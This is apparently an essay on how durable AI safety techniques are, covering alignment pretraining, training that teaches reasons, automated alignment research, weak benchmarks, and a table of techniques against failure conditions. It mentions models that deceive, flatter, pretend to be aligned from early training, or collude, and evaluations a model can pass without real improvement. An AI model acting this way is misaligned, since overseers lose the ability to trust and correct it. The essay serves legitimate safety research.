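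After the usual correction stage, models trained on the added text still misbehaved about a quarter as often as the others. Adding the text only near the end of pretraining gave roughly half the benefit with about a tenth as much text. General abilities hardly changed. Filtering was less dependable, because after the correction stage, models trained on text about bad AI behaviour sometimes did slightly better than those that were not.

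The principle came back with a different implementation, as unsupervised pretraining did in vision. Korbak and colleagues labelled ordinary text as good or bad, while the 2026 team wrote new text about AI. Researchers do not know whether the effect holds in models hundreds of times larger.

### Does good behaviour spread to new situations?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) studied how far such training carries over, using older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour almost to zero on a quite different task, in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

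Training on situations that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but it made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought both methods worked, and could not have known that one of them taught the model little beyond the test.

Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible if how well training generalizes depends on what it teaches, as Kutasov and colleagues' comparison suggests. Their results would then favour teaching reasons over drilling particular cases. But the evidence comes from a few experiments by one company on its own models, so it is too early to call this a general rule.

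### Techniques without a trusted score

A developer who replaces an activation function can check the loss on new text, and a lower loss usually means a better model. Safety researchers have no equally good measure. They can count known kinds of failure, but a low count doesn't show that a system is safe in untested situations.

Progress can be quick when failures can be counted. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had Claude work on ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude took one failure at a time, searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and tested them. Claude found fixes for all ten failures, and these improved the target benchmarks without harming the models' abilities. Its best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced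 researchers.

Techniques for measurable failures may therefore start to replace one another as quickly as small capabilities improvements do. But Anthropic says measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to its failures, is enormously challenging. Kutasov and colleagues' misleading test shows why a better benchmark score isn't enough. And *TASTE* found that where no benchmark exists, models are still poor at judging which safety proposals experts would prefer.

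Without a trusted score, a technique that doesn't work can persist. Guided backpropagation produced attractive maps for years before anyone tried it on a network with random weights, and SAEs scored well on measures that partly random SAEs nearly match. Bad techniques can also persist in capabilities research, but eventually someone trains a better model without them. A safety technique, however, might fail only in a rare situation that hasn't come up yet.

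Developers can make the opposite mistake and drop a sound safety technique because using it requires too many sacrifices. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. Developers also drop capabilities techniques that need too many resources, as they did with Hessian-free optimisation, but a developer who commits those resources gets a better model. A safety technique may instead prevent an accident, and much of that benefit goes to other people.

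Iterated amplification, a safety technique from 2018, may have been dropped. A person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained this way, and they attribute this to the cost of having a person divide up every task. Nobody has shown that the technique fails or that it works at scale.

So adoption is a weaker sign of quality in safety than in capabilities. DeepMind's interpretability team has tried to reduce this problem by choosing better measurements. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, the team's lead, recommends proxy tasks that stand in for the problems researchers care about and can be tested on today's models. These tasks make progress visible, but the accuracy of a forecast based on them depends on how well they match the real problems.

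### Shared failures

Many developers plan to use several imperfect safety techniques together. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the risk stays at 10%. If a situation that defeats all of them has a 2% chance of occurring, adding more techniques with the same weakness can't bring the risk below 2%.

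Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail: high cost, extreme or sudden gains in ability, systems that pretend to be aligned from early in training, collusion between systems, bad behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

| Technique | Basic idea | Is cost a problem? | Conditions that make it fail |
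|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge answers | No | 5 |
| RLAIF | An AI system judges answers | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | Unclear | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change directions in activations | No | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks into parts for weaker systems | Yes | 2 |
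| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not act | Yes | 1, and 2 unclear |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under all five conditions that make RLHF fail, so adding either to RLHF may provide less protection than it seems to. Dung and Mai suggest more work on combining debate with representation engineering, as the two have mostly different weaknesses. The one weakness they share is dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

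The low numbers at the bottom of the table are less reliable than the high ones at the top. Researchers have studied RLHF in many large models and know a lot about how it fails, while nobody has trained a leading system with either of the last two techniques. The table also doesn't count some problems that Dung and Mai raise in their discussion, such as that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

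RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all start from a pretrained model and adjust it with feedback. This overlap matters for forecasting as well as for safety, because all three could be abandoned at once if developers stopped building models that way. The rise of the transformer similarly determined whether several techniques lasted.

### Will work on today's models carry over?

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that developers might reach human-level AI without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI. If he is right, making current kinds of systems safe is direct practice for making human-level AI safe.

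Sceptics reply that a change in technology could make both the problems and the solutions obsolete. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. A planner of the time would have worked on removing it, but cars solved the problem and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes, that the planner could not have prepared for. Road injuries remained a problem, but the solutions changed, and airbags do not resemble anything that protected people from runaway horses.

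So far the evidence mostly supports Christiano. In the late 2010s, sceptics suggested that gradient-based learning, reinforcement learning and the separation of training from use might all be obsolete within decades. All three are still central to the leading models of 2026. Learning from human preferences has also survived the shift to large language models, which did not exist when Christiano and colleagues demonstrated it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. But less than ten years have passed, so the sceptics could still be right.

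A technique also has to keep working as systems of the same kind become more capable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones. Human feedback, for example, could work on current models and fail on later ones with the same architecture. It works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Dung and Mai expect it to break down when a system's work is too far beyond what people can check.

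Learning from feedback will very likely still be in use in 2031. The Lindy rule gives a technique from 2017 a 64% chance of lasting another five years, which is probably too low because RLHF is commercially useful and the principle has already outlasted its first algorithms. The share of the judging done by people may well keep shrinking. DPO and GRPO are much less likely to last, since developers can replace either without giving up learning from feedback.

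SAEs will probably remain one of several tools for finding unexpected patterns, but they seem unlikely to become the standard way to explain a whole model. Randomisation tests are more likely to last than any of the methods they test, because they take little compute and every new method needs one. Alignment pretraining has the widest range of possible outcomes. It seems to reduce performance only slightly, and its benefit persists through later training, but the published evidence only covers models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A test on a leading model would resolve more of the uncertainty than another series of tests on small models, but only a few companies can afford to run one.
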